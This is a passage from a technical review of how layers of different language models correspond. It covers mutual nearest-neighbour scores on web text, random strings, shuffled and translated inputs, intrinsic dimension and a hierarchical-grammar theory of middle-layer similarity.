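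Wang and colleagues found a two-to-one ratio between Mamba and Pythia layers by searching for a Mamba counterpart to each Pythia feature. When they searched in the opposite direction, the first seven Mamba layers mostly matched the first three Pythia layers, whereas a two-to-one ratio would pair those three with six Mamba layers. They attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of layers with simple features, such as those that respond to a single token. The two models share a tokeniser and training data, which makes them easier to compare than models from different companies.

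Some pairs of models don't show this correspondence at all. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared several early language models layer by layer. They found a clear diagonal between BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24. But when they compared BERT with XLNet, another transformer of the time, the lower layers of XLNet were most similar to the higher layers of BERT. They suspect this is due to the training objectives. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders. In separate experiments, BERT mostly needed its higher layers to do well on language tasks, while XLNet's lower and middle layers were enough. All 24 models in the newer study learned to predict the next token, so it can't show whether the diagonal would also appear between models trained on different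 objectives.

### Whether some depths agree more than others

For each layer, Wolfram and Schein recorded the similarity score with its best match in the other model. This score varied little with depth, so middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones. One might expect the layers nearest the input and the output to be most similar, because the text and the prediction task constrain them most directly.

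Wu and colleagues had reported that lower layers are more similar than higher ones across architectures. Their models were versions of BERT, GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELMo, which mostly uses recurrent networks instead of attention. They ran the models on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text, and recorded an activation for each word rather than each text. Several measures, most clearly linear CKA, gave higher scores across models for the lower layers. They attribute this to the lower layers being closer to the input, which is the same for all models. This explanation fits a control in which the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained ones, which may do little more than pass the input along.

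Both results may be right for the models tested. The older models had different training objectives, so their higher layers had to prepare different outputs, and Wu and colleagues noticed that the objective considerably affected similarity. The newer models all have the same objective, which is a reason to expect their late layers to be similar. The studies also used different similarity measures and defined a single input differently, and either difference could affect how similarity changes with depth.

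The choice of measure alone can change which layers of two models appear most similar. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, using features that sparse autoencoders extracted from each layer. The middle layers are the most similar under SVCCA and RSA, but individual features correlate much more strongly in the early and late layers. The layer pairs with the highest correlations include layer 2 of both models and layer 6 of both models, which looks like the one-to-one match of early layers again, even though one model has 26 layers and the other 42.

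Wang and colleagues also found that correlations between matched features fall with depth, which they attribute to the features becoming more complex. Features that respond to a single token match almost perfectly across models. Two models may also have matching features for a broader theme that respond more strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation. Later layers could therefore share as many themes as early ones and still have lower correlations.

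The newest evidence suggests that models are less similar in their middle layers than at either end. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared four transformers and a Mamba model, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on two sets of 160 short English texts. They used RSA with cosine distances and averaged the activations over all tokens. They compared only layers at the same relative depth, so their results can't show whether those layers match each other best. The average correlation between two models' distances was above 0.9 at the embedding layer, where shared words are enough to explain it. It was lowest a quarter of the way through, stayed between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network, and rose to about 0.65 at the final layer.

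Averaging over tokens may have caused part of this dip. In the middle layers of the four transformers, 98 to 99.8% of the variance lay in just two directions, which is what massive activations at the first token would produce. The Mamba model had no such plateau. The middle layers also had more in common than the correlations suggest. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and tested whether it could pick out the matching text from 32 held-out texts. It succeeded 56 to 67% of the time in the middle layers and about 82% of the time at the final layer, compared with 3% for guessing. Some of the difference between depths therefore remains even with this more flexible method. The finding of equal similarity at all depths applies to last-token neighbour lists, and it would be risky to assume it for other measures.

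### Newer models and remaining doubts

All 24 models in the main experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies cover some newer families, but only indirectly. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how Qwen3 models represent the same abstract rule expressed in different vocabularies. The base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters go through the same pattern, over a shallower range of depths in the smallest and a broader one in the largest. One would expect this kind of stretching from the web-text experiment, though this comparison is within a single family.

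The relative depth of a particular kind of information can vary considerably across model families. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) finds that the best layer for comparing how models represent emotions lies at 39.3% of the depth of Llama 3.2 3B and 37.5% of that of Llama 3.1 8B, but ranges from 25% to 58% across the full set of models. Even when two models' layers correspond roughly in proportion to depth over thousands of web texts, that correspondence may be quite loose for one specific property.

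*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses CKA to compare layers within each of 13 models, including four from the Qwen3 family. It finds blocks of similar layers, and also high similarity between early and late layers. In contrast, the affinity matrices based on neighbour lists have low values in the corners, where early layers of one model are compared with late layers of another. Massive activations might explain the difference. They dominate CKA and occur mainly in the middle layers, so they could make early and late layers look similar to each other and different from the middle. Whether this explanation holds depends on which tokens the study recorded. None of these studies repeats the full experiment, with neighbour lists for all layers of models from different companies, on models released in 2025 or 2026.

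It is also unclear how independently the models were trained. Several of the 276 pairs consist of a base model and its own instruction-tuned version, which have much in common. Even models from different companies probably share much of their training data, since most developers draw on the same public web pages. Wu and colleagues raised the same concern about models from one family and noted that training large models on controlled data is too expensive for most researchers. They also found that untrained models from the same family resemble each other more than untrained models from different families do. Wolfram and Schein include no untrained models, so their experiment can't separate the effects of training from those of the transformer design. However, the diagonal also appears in pairs that include Falcon Mamba, which has no attention, so it doesn't depend on the two models sharing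 an architecture.

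## Comparing all layers of two models on random strings

Wolfram and Schein repeated their comparison with 2,048 random strings of 100 characters instead of the web texts. They kept the same models, read-out and similarity score, so differences from the earlier affinity matrices come from the change in inputs.

Many pairs of layers still have high scores, but in different parts of the matrix. Early layers of one model are similar to early layers of the other, as on web text, but they are also similar to its late layers. The middle layers of different models are dissimilar. The following matrix shows this pattern with invented scores.

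| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Middle layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Late layers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On web text, an early layer best matches a layer at about the same relative depth in the other model, but on random strings it matches any early or late layer about equally well. This also suggests that each model's late layers return to the grouping found in its early layers, because if an early Llama layer agrees strongly with both an early and a late Gemma layer, those two Gemma layers very probably agree with each other too. In the ice-climbing example, by contrast, layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common.

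### What the heat maps can show

Wolfram and Schein present these results only as heat maps, grids in which colour stands for the score, so readers can see where scores are high but not exactly how high. This matters most for the middle layers, which could share a little structure that is too faint to see in the colours. A score of 0.05 would look almost like zero next to a score of 0.5, but it would be about ten times the chance level of 0.0049.

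The claim that there is no diagonal also rests on the heat maps, since Wolfram and Schein ran their statistical tests only on web text. Comparing the average scores on and off the diagonal would not have shown whether there is one. The invented matrix averages 0.37 on the diagonal and 0.23 off it, although nothing in it progresses with depth. This is because a diagonal cell always pairs two outer layers or two middle layers, while many other cells pair an outer layer with a middle one.

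A better check would be to plot each layer's best match, as Wolfram and Schein did for web text. If the diagonal has disappeared, an early layer's best match should fall at either end of the other model, and the best matches should not move steadily from one layer to the next.

### How much the last characters explain

Wolfram and Schein looked at the neighbour lists and found that early and late layers tend to group strings by their last few characters. For example, any two strings ending in "Uc" are generally near neighbours in these layers.

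Grouping by the last character alone is enough for a score of about 10/21.8, or 0.46, if the strings use 94 different characters (Wolfram and Schein don't list theirs). More generally, with an alphabet of *A* characters and groups that have more than *k* members, the expected score is

k / ((n − 1)/A) = A · k/(n − 1),

which is *A* times the chance level. For 94 characters, agreement on a single character out of 100 therefore produces a score 94 times as high as chance. The true figure is slightly higher, at about 0.48, because the groups vary in size and small groups raise the average more than large ones lower it.

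Wolfram and Schein calculate that two unrelated layers would reach a score of 0.4 with a probability of about 10 to the power of −143,449. The exponent shouldn't be taken literally, because they use a normal approximation, which is unreliable so far from the average. Even so, such a score clearly can't arise by chance, although one shared character is enough to produce it.

Strings that share their last two characters, as in the "Uc" example, can account for only a small part of the score. A string has 0.23 such partners on average, and about 79% of strings have none. If two layers had only these partners in common, their score would be about 0.03. If both layers ranked these partners first and filled the other places with strings that have the same last character, the score would rise only from 0.46 to 0.47. Most of the ten places must therefore go to strings with a looser resemblance.

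A slightly more complex rule gives a much higher expected score, roughly 0.7. Under this rule, both layers select strings with the same last character and, among these, prefer strings whose second-last character is of the same kind (lowercase letter, capital, digit or punctuation mark). So even a very high score between early and late layers could result from the form of the last two characters alone.

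Shuffling only among strings with the same last character would show whether the layers agree on anything beyond that character. For example, if the real score were 0.7 and the shuffled scores were near 0.48, the layers would share some other property, though it could still be a surface feature.

### Why late layers group strings by their ending

Early layers group strings this way because the last-token activation starts as the vector for the last token, and the first few layers don't change it much. This grouping may not require any training, since Wu and colleagues found that the bottom layers of trained models resemble many layers of untrained ones. Repeating their comparison with untrained models on random strings would show how much of the early agreement depends on training.

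It is harder to explain why the late layers group strings by ending when the middle layers don't. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimates how much information a token's activation contains about that token at each layer. In a model trained to predict the next token, this information decreases with depth, while information about the output increases. If current models behave the same way, their late layers contain less information about the last token than their middle layers do, so retaining the last token can't by itself explain the difference in grouping.

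A more likely explanation is that late layers group strings by the model's prediction of what comes next. In a random string, the last few characters contain nearly all the information useful for that prediction. A capital followed by a lowercase letter might make another lowercase letter likely, whatever the previous 98 characters were. Strings with the same ending would then produce similar predictions, which would require similar activations just before the output.

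This would also explain why different models agree. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) compares only last-layer activations at the final token, partly because models use different tokenisers. It argues that these activations have a similar meaning across models because every model uses them to predict the next token. The argument is much weaker for middle layers, whose activations can differ freely as long as later layers can use them.

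One could test whether late layers follow the predictions or the endings by finding strings that end differently but lead a model to predict similar tokens. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses a suitable method on artificial languages. It correlates the table of similarities between a model's activations with two ideal tables, one based on meaning and one that separates inputs whenever their output labels differ. For random strings, one ideal table could represent shared last characters and the other shared predictions. If the explanation is right, early layers should correlate better with the endings table and late layers with the predictions table.

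Late layers can group strings by ending and still retain information about the rest of the string. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) looks for different texts whose last-token activations in the final layer are as close as possible. In most of the close pairs it examines, the texts differ only in extra line breaks at the end. The earlier content must therefore influence the distances too, since otherwise unrelated texts with the same ending would be just as close. A set of random strings contains no near-duplicates, but every string still receives ten neighbours, however distant, and a shared ending may be the closest resemblance available.

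### Later work with random characters

No later study appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer comparison on random strings. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, gives random characters to several models, but measures only their output probabilities. The measure is

1 − H/log V,

where *H* is the entropy of the next-token distribution (how spread out the probabilities are) and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. It is 0 if all tokens are equally probable and 1 if one token has all the probability.

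Hryszko compared Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B on five kinds of prompt with little or no meaning. The models have different developers and tokenisers, but each one's average distance from an even distribution was between 0.295 and 0.300. Random characters gave the lowest average across the three models, 0.268, compared with 0.314 for an empty prompt. Mamba2 was much further from an even distribution, at about 0.54 on random characters.

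These results are only weak evidence that the late layers of different transformers treat random strings alike, because two models can concentrate their probabilities to the same degree on entirely different tokens. The measure is also an average over about 500 tokens that each model generates after the prompt, so it mostly reflects how the model continues its own text. To connect the outputs to the affinity matrices, one would need to take each model's predictions immediately after each random string and check whether two models make similar predictions for the same groups of strings.

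### Why the middle layers disagree

Wolfram and Schein tentatively suggest that middle layers may be less susceptible to superficial features and therefore produce less structured activations on random strings. This makes one claim about which features determine a middle layer's neighbour lists and another about how the activations within a single layer are arranged, and a low score between two models doesn't establish either.

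Doshi and colleagues propose a theory of how middle layers might come to depend less on surface features. They study artificial languages in which each sentence is generated from a tree of hidden symbols, with the most abstract symbol at the top and the tokens at the bottom. The best way to predict the next token is to pass evidence up the tree from the tokens already seen, then down towards the next one. This takes seven steps in a tree of four levels. If successive layers carry out these steps in order, the middle layers contain the most abstract information.

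Doshi and colleagues also trained separate transformers on two such languages, which shared the upper levels of the tree but not the lower ones. When the two models processed translations of the same sentences, their middle layers were the most similar, which is the reverse of the pattern on random strings. These results can both fit the theory if middle layers represent abstract content similarly and random strings have none. But Doshi and colleagues did not test random strings, and in their theoretical network the middle layers retain the evidence from the lower levels because later steps depend on it. The middle layers could therefore still contain information about the characters that does not determine which strings are neighbours.

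Evidence from single models supports this possibility. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a linear classifier could use the last token's activation at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recover how often each character occurs in an input. For random letters, accuracy rose steeply in the first two or three layers, levelled off or fell slightly until about layer 20, and then rose again. This resembles the pattern in the affinity matrices, but accuracy falls only slightly, whereas the agreement between models largely disappears. The classifier also recovers character counts for the whole input, so its accuracy could differ from that of a classifier trained to recover only the last two characters.

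Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained classifiers to recover individual tokens from the activations of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They found that information about the current and preceding tokens disappears rapidly in the early layers at the end of a multi-token word or name, but found no such effect at other positions. They suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word.

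A random string seldom ends in a word, so information about its last tokens should usually remain in the middle layers. However, Feucht and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on ordinary text, and the effect isn't confined to words. One of the sequences with the strongest effect in Llama-2-7b was a row of 72 equals signs. Training the same classifiers on random strings would show whether the ending can still be recovered from the middle layers. If it can be in both models, the models share this information, and their neighbour lists differ because something else affects the distances more.

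Wolfram and Schein report that the middle layers don't follow the pattern, but they don't give the proportion of each string's ten neighbours that share its last character at each layer. This proportion would be about one in 94 by chance, and close to 100% if the strings were perfectly grouped by last character. Without it, we can't tell whether the grouping fades gradually with depth or stops within a few layers.

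### Other properties that differ between models

Middle layers may group random strings by other surface features, and different models may weight these differently. One model might group strings by how many digits they contain, and another by whether they happen to contain short words or resemble computer code. The score between the models would then be low, even though their middle layers would be just as superficial as the outer ones.

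In that case, the neighbours within each model should have something in common. A researcher could compute simple properties of every string, such as the number of digits, capitals and tokens, and test whether neighbours resemble each other more than random pairs do. If they did in both models, but in different properties, that would support this explanation over that of Wolfram and Schein. Finding no resemblance would be less informative, because the neighbours could share a property that wasn't tested.

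A stronger test would compare models that differ only in their random starting weights, because their training data, architecture and tokeniser could not explain any disagreement. The five GPT-2 models used to study universal neurons would be suitable. If their middle layers disagree on random strings, each model has probably learned its own way of representing such inputs. If they agree, the disagreement between Llama and Gemma must come from differences in their data, architectures or tokenisers.

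### Neighbours that are hardly nearer than other strings

Mutual k-NN always takes the ten nearest strings, even if they are barely nearer than the rest. If the activations of random strings pointed in independent directions, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarities between strings would have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Among 2,047 other strings, the tenth-nearest would have a similarity of about 0.04, and the eleventh-nearest would typically be only 0.0005 lower. A small difference between two models could therefore completely change the list of nearest strings.

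This is close to what Wolfram and Schein mean by "less structured activations", but it doesn't require the middle layers to ignore surface features. Two models could encode the same properties of a string and still give it different neighbours, because many strings are almost equally distant from it. The example probably exaggerates the problem, since real activations are less evenly spread. Measuring the distances would show by how much. If the tenth-nearest string is hardly nearer than the hundredth, the neighbour lists in that layer carry little information.

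A low score between two models could mean that their neighbour lists are unstable, or that the lists are stable but depend on different properties. Comparing adjacent layers of one model wouldn't show which, because each layer starts from the previous layer's activation and so inherits even arbitrary neighbours. One could replace the first ten characters of every string, run the same model again and compare each layer's lists before and after. If a middle layer groups strings by a stable property such as the number of digits, much of each list should stay the same, but if the strings are nearly equidistant, most of it should change. The early layers provide a reference, because their lists should hardly change while the strings' endings stay the same.

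### Different tokenisers

Different tokenisers split random strings differently, which could also make models disagree. But this difference affects the input directly, so it would probably reduce agreement most in the early layers, where agreement is strong. Tokenisers could explain the result only if the different splits mattered more as attention combined the tokens over successive layers, then mattered less towards the output. This is possible, especially if late layers mainly reflect predictions, but it is a more complicated explanation.

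Comparing models with the same tokeniser would test it. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) does this for ordinary text, comparing transformers with state-space models (the family that includes Mamba) on 10,000 tokens of web text, using mutual k-NN with *k* = 10. Because all the models receive the same tokens, it can compare the neighbours of each token rather than of each text. It finds high agreement at corresponding depths. The comparison also includes models with random weights. Running it on random strings would rule out differences between tokenisers as an explanation.

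Wolfram and Schein's set already includes suitable models, such as the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which share a tokeniser. Their heat maps cover all pairs, but they don't discuss random strings separately for models from the same family. If the middle layers agree within families but not between them, different tokenisers are a plausible cause, though models from the same family also share much of their training data. If the middle layers disagree within families too, different tokenisers can't be the main reason.

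### The choice of the last token

Random strings with the same ending could be neighbours because the activation is read at the last token, where the ending is. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds a related bias in a small eight-layer transformer trained on OpenWebText. It measures how informative the computations at earlier positions are about the final state from which the model predicts the next token. The most recent positions are the most informative at every layer.

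This bias could produce the agreement between outer layers, but it can't easily explain the disagreement between middle layers, because all layers are read out the same way. The outer and middle layers could differ if the last position contains mostly local information in early and late layers and more information about the whole string in between. The middle layers would then have more information for comparing strings, and two models might use it differently.

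Averaging the activations over all tokens would help to distinguish these cases, since it should largely remove the grouping by ending. If the early and late layers no longer agreed, their agreement would have depended on using only the last position. They might still agree, for example because strings with similar character counts have similar averages. If the middle layers began to agree, the models would have shared information about the strings that was missing from the last position or had little effect on distances there.

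The averages must leave out the first token because of its massive activations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* does so after finding that averages over all tokens gave almost any two words a cosine similarity close to 1.000. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) instead clips activations at the 95th percentile of their absolute value before normalising them. Random strings are full of punctuation marks, so it would be sensible to try both methods.

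### Random strings with a smaller alphabet

Several of these explanations are hard to test with an alphabet of 94 characters, because few strings share more than their last character. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) uses random strings for a different purpose, but its design would help here. Its strings contain only 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 different letters, and each letter is a separate token. If two models both have these single letters in their vocabularies, feeding in the token IDs directly would also rule out tokeniser differences.

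The table gives approximate values for 2,048 strings and lists of ten neighbours. The last column assumes that both layers put strings with the same last two characters first and then fill any remaining places arbitrarily from strings with the same last character.

| Size of alphabet | Other strings with the same last character | Other strings with the same last two | Score if layers share only the last character | Score if they put matches on the last two first |
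|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 21.8 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 26 | 78.7 | 3.0 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 157 | 12.1 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

With 94 characters, the two rules predict almost the same score, so the affinity matrix can't show whether the layers use one character or two. The predictions are far apart with 13 letters. Each string would also have about 12 others with the same last two letters, enough to shuffle inputs within each group. One could then remove the effect of both letters and test whether the early, middle or late layers of two models still represent the rest of the string similarly.

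A drawback of the smaller alphabet is that a long sequence of single-letter tokens may be even further from the training data than an ordinary random string, because normal tokenisers usually merge pairs of lowercase letters. The models might therefore process it differently. Running the original strings alongside the new ones would show whether the contrast between outer and middle layers remains with the smaller alphabet.

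## Shuffled, translated and corrupted inputs

Random strings lack words, grammar, topic and meaning, and any of these gaps could explain why the middle layers of different models differ on them. Shuffling a text, translating it or replacing some of its words removes less at once. Researchers have mostly studied shuffled and corrupted text in one model at a time, measuring how the changes affect the shape of the model's activations. They have also compared different models layer by layer on translations and instructions.

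### The dimension of a shuffled text

A thread that winds through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the distance along the thread, locates any point on it. A language model's activations have thousands of coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension is usually in the tens.

Estimators work from the distances between neighbours. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows like r to the power d. Doubling the number of neighbours then multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d), so

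d ≈ log 2 / log(r₂ₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ratio of 1.41 gives a dimension of about 2, and a ratio of 1.07 gives about 10. Viswanathan and colleagues mainly use an estimator called GRIDE, which fits a single d to the ratios for all points. They compare the distances to the second and fourth neighbours.

The points in their study are the 1,024 tokens of one text. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension peaks in the early to middle layers. They shuffled one text in blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 tokens, and the peak rose as the blocks got smaller. Averaged over all 2,244 texts, the peak was also higher for fully shuffled text than for ordinary text. They repeated the comparison on six texts in Llama, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, averaging over 20 random orders of each text, and found much the same pattern. Six texts is a small sample, but two other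 estimators also gave a higher dimension for shuffled text in Llama.

Replacing words with random ones has a similar effect. In a test that replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikipedia text, Llama's average dimension was already clearly higher at 10%, and at most layers the increase levelled off once about half the words were random. The largest differences were in layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29 of 32.

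The rise may largely reflect how uncertain the model is about the next token. Texts that a model predicts badly have a higher dimension in all four models studied, from the early layers onwards. In OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation is about 0.7. Near the output, there is a simple reason to expect this. If a model spreads its probability at random over *D* candidate tokens, the expected entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D,

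which is 1.9 for 10 candidates and 2.6 for 20. More directions of variation among the predictions therefore go with more uncertainty. It is less obvious why the correlation should appear so early, though texts with a high dimension in the inner layers also tend to have one in the last layer.

### The dimension of many shuffled texts

Shuffling has the opposite effect when each point is a whole text, as in comparisons between models. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, sampled 20-token sequences from three text collections and kept only the last token's activation. In four of their five models, the dimension rose at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it peaked later, between layers 17 and 23. On shuffled versions of the collections, the dimension stayed low at every layer.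 Untrained models had no peak, and Pythia's peak grew during training.

Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced this reversal on their own texts. They suggest that shuffled sequences have a lower dimension because their last tokens share less meaning. However, they explain the rise within a single text by citing evidence that shared meaning lowers the dimension, so the two explanations conflict. A simpler explanation is that a model can extract many properties from coherent text, such as its topic, its tense and who is speaking, and these vary from one text to the next. It can extract fewer such properties from shuffled text, so its activations vary in fewer ways. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' view that the peak depends on meaningful linguistic processing.

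Using information imbalance, they also found that the layers at the peak predict one another's neighbours across different models, but not the neighbours in the first layers or in later ones. If coherent text produces both the peak and the agreement, shuffling should weaken the agreement between middle layers, as random strings do. Computing affinity matrices for texts shuffled in blocks of 64, 16 and 4 words would show how coherent a text must be for the diagonal to appear.

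Random strings are more likely to be nearly equidistant in the middle layers if their dimension is high, and this would make their neighbour lists unstable. With a dimension of 10, the twentieth-nearest input is typically 7% further away than the tenth, but with a dimension of 40 the gap is less than 2%. Shuffled text has a low dimension across texts, so its neighbours should be at fairly distinct distances. If random strings behave the same way, near-equidistance is a poor explanation for the disagreement between models. Measuring the dimension on the random strings themselves would settle this more directly.

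### How the last word affects neighbours

An estimate of dimension can change greatly with the choice of texts. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) first compared texts ending in nouns with texts ending in prepositions. The noun texts had a higher dimension at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but they ended in more than 2,600 different nouns, while the others ended in only about 43 different prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each type and 400 texts per word, the preposition texts had the higher dimension.

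They explain this by counting neighbours. Suppose *N* texts end in *n* different words, N/n for each word, and texts with the same last word are always closest together. If *k* is smaller than N/n, a text's *k* nearest neighbours can all share its last word, and the estimator measures how that word's activation varies with context. If *k* is larger, some neighbours must end in other words, and the estimate starts to reflect how different words are arranged. The change should therefore begin at n = N/k, and it did in all eight models they tested.

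This probably does not explain the shuffling effect that Cheng and colleagues found. They cut their sequences without regard to sentence boundaries, so the last tokens of both the ordinary and the shuffled sequences should follow the usual token frequencies, and the number of different last tokens should be about the same in both.

However, the assumption behind the count matters when comparing neighbour lists. Osman and colleagues tested it on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, almost all of a passage's nearest neighbours ended in the same noun, even when each noun ended only two passages. In the last layers, the proportion fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the sets with the most nouns. With random strings, by contrast, the middle layers stop grouping inputs by their endings, and the late layers do group them this way. One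 possible reason is that a noun has a meaning as well as a spelling, so middle layers may group passages by what the noun means.

Cheng and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that nearest neighbours in the high-dimensional layers are often far apart in the first layer, and inferred that these layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. The different texts may partly explain the discrepancy. In ordinary samples, many last tokens occur only once, so their nearest neighbours have to end in a different token. But the strong grouping by noun suggests that the middle layers still encode the last word. A change in neighbours is not enough to show that a layer has lost information.

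The choice of endings can therefore change an affinity matrix considerably. With 10,000 passages and 1,000 nouns, each passage has nine others with the same noun. Two layers that rank these nine first would have a mutual k-NN score of at least 0.9, even if they shared nothing else. With 25 nouns, each passage has 399 others with the same noun, and two layers that share only the grouping by noun would score 10/399, or about 0.025. In the set with 1,000 nouns, early and middle layers could look almost identical across models, which would hide any diagonal among them.

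### Repeated tokens and random tokens

Repetition removes variety within a text and random tokens increase it. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measure this variety with an entropy. They take the table of dot products between the activations of all tokens in a text and compute its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the total squared length lies along each main direction. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th direction, the entropy is

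S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and exp(S) is roughly the number of directions that the tokens use.

*Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, applied this measure to extreme inputs in Pythia 410M. More repetition lowered the entropy in the middle layers, and tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary raised it. Without normalisation for length, the entropy was also higher for longer random inputs. It changed most in the middle layers. Like the dimension of a single text, this entropy describes how varied the tokens are, so two models could both have a high entropy on random tokens and still differ completely in which inputs they represent as similar.

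A text that repeats a single token is an extreme case that one can work out exactly for a model like Pythia. Pythia uses positions only to compute the attention weights. Attention then takes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, and if these vectors are identical, the average is the same whatever the weights. Every position therefore has the same activation after the first layer, and by the same argument after every later layer, so the entropy is zero. The last-token activation also doesn't depend on how often the token occurs, so inputs that repeat the same token 50 and 100 times are duplicates in the comparison.

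On ordinary text, the entropy and the intrinsic dimension seem to conflict. In models trained to predict the next token, Skean and colleagues find that the middle layers compress their activations, whereas the dimension peaks in the early to middle layers. Massive activations could explain the difference. Suppose one direction has 99.9% of the total squared length and 99 other directions share the rest equally. Then exp(S) is only 1.01, however varied the other tokens are. The GRIDE estimate of dimension is hardly affected, because it compares each token's distances to its nearest neighbours, and a single token with a huge activation is seldom among them.

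### English in one model and German in the other

When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English book texts and the other the German translations, the similarity scores were much lower than when both models got the same language. A weak diagonal remained, and the middle layers resembled each other more than they resembled early or late layers.

The agreement may come partly from characters' names rather than meaning. Passages from the same novel share these names, which are often spelled the same in both languages, so both models could group passages by book. Shuffling the pairs only within each book would test whether the models agree beyond this grouping. As with random strings, the results are available only as heat maps. The colours here cover a smaller range of scores to make a faint pattern visible, so comparing them directly with those for web text would overstate the agreement.

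Even so, the result contrasts with random strings, where the middle layers disagree. In both cases, the models seem to agree in the layers that process what the two inputs share, which is surface form for random strings and meaning for translations.

### A theory of why translations agree in the middle

Doshi and colleagues explain this agreement by assuming that real text has a hierarchy like their artificial languages do, with upper levels that all languages share. In the main version of the artificial grammar, a single symbol grows into a 16-token sentence in four rounds. Each round replaces every symbol with an ordered pair of symbols from the level below. Each level has an alphabet of 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible replacement pairs. No pair can come from more than one symbol, so a complete sentence determines the whole tree above it.

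Translations share the upper part of the tree, which is generated once and then expanded with each language's own lower-level rules and symbols. The number of language-specific levels (1, 2 or 3) measures how distant the languages are.

The evidence that the best possible predictor passes up and down the tree takes the form of beliefs. A belief is a list of 16 numbers that indicate how well each symbol at a node fits the tokens seen so far. On the way up, the belief in a parent symbol *b* is

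u(b) = Σ u(a₁) · u(a₂),

where the sum includes all pairs (a₁, a₂) that the rules for *b* can produce. On the way down, the predictor combines the belief about each parent with the evidence from neighbouring branches.

In the theoretical network, each layer on the way up adds beliefs about one more level and keeps the earlier ones. Only the middle layers therefore contain beliefs about all the levels the languages share, so the similarity is highest there. It is never perfect, because these layers also contain language-specific beliefs.

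Eight-layer transformers trained on sentences from these grammars behaved much like the theoretical network. On 2,048 pairs of translated sentences, the similarity of the middle layers was lower when the languages shared fewer levels. Similarity also increased with the amount of training data and was lower for a language that made up only a small part of that data. If this holds for real models, the English–German diagonal should be fainter for models trained on little German, which one could check among the 24 models.

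When the pretrained model OLMo-3-7B processes English and Polish translations, the similarity is also highest in its middle layers. This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because earlier studies had already found such peaks and the theory was built to explain them.

A better test is a new prediction about what each layer adds. If a layer keeps the earlier beliefs and adds a more abstract one, then removing whatever the previous layer can predict linearly should leave mostly the new and more abstract part. Doshi and colleagues call this remainder layerwise novelty and compute it as

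r(ℓ) = x(ℓ) − W x(ℓ−1) − b,

with *W* and *b* fitted by regression. In OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, the novelty was more similar across translations than the full activations were at most layers. In their wider tests, which added a third model and more language pairs, simply subtracting the previous layer's activation gave less consistent improvements.

The theory depends on how sentences mix languages. The main experiments replace 10% of the language-specific branches in each sentence with branches from the other language. Without this mixing, the trained transformers appear to use a shortcut that combines all the evidence in one last step, and similarity then peaks close to the output. The shortcut requires every sentence to have the same tree shape. With a grammar that varies the tree shapes, which is closer to real language, similarity again peaked in the middle.

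In the experiment with books, Wolfram and Schein compare two models at the last token, while the OLMo test compares a single model, OLMo-3-7B, on text in two languages and averages over tokens. Similarity is highest in the middle layers in both experiments, so the result does not seem to depend on whether one or two models are used, or on whether the analysis uses the last token or an average.

### Strings without upper levels

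Random strings have no upper levels of structure for the middle layers to encode, but working through the grammar of Doshi and colleagues suggests that this alone does not explain why the middle layers differ between models.

At each level of the grammar, 64 of the 256 possible pairs of symbols have a parent, so a random pair of tokens has a parent with probability 1/4. Four random tokens form a valid branch only if three pairs are valid, which has probability 1/64. A complete sentence of 16 tokens requires 15 valid pairs, and about one random string in a billion meets that requirement. Nearly every random string contains a pair with no parent near the bottom of the tree.

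For a pair without a parent, the formula gives every candidate symbol a belief of zero. These beliefs cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, so the ideal calculation has no answer. A trained transformer's behavior in this case depends on how it approximates the calculation, which the theory does not specify.

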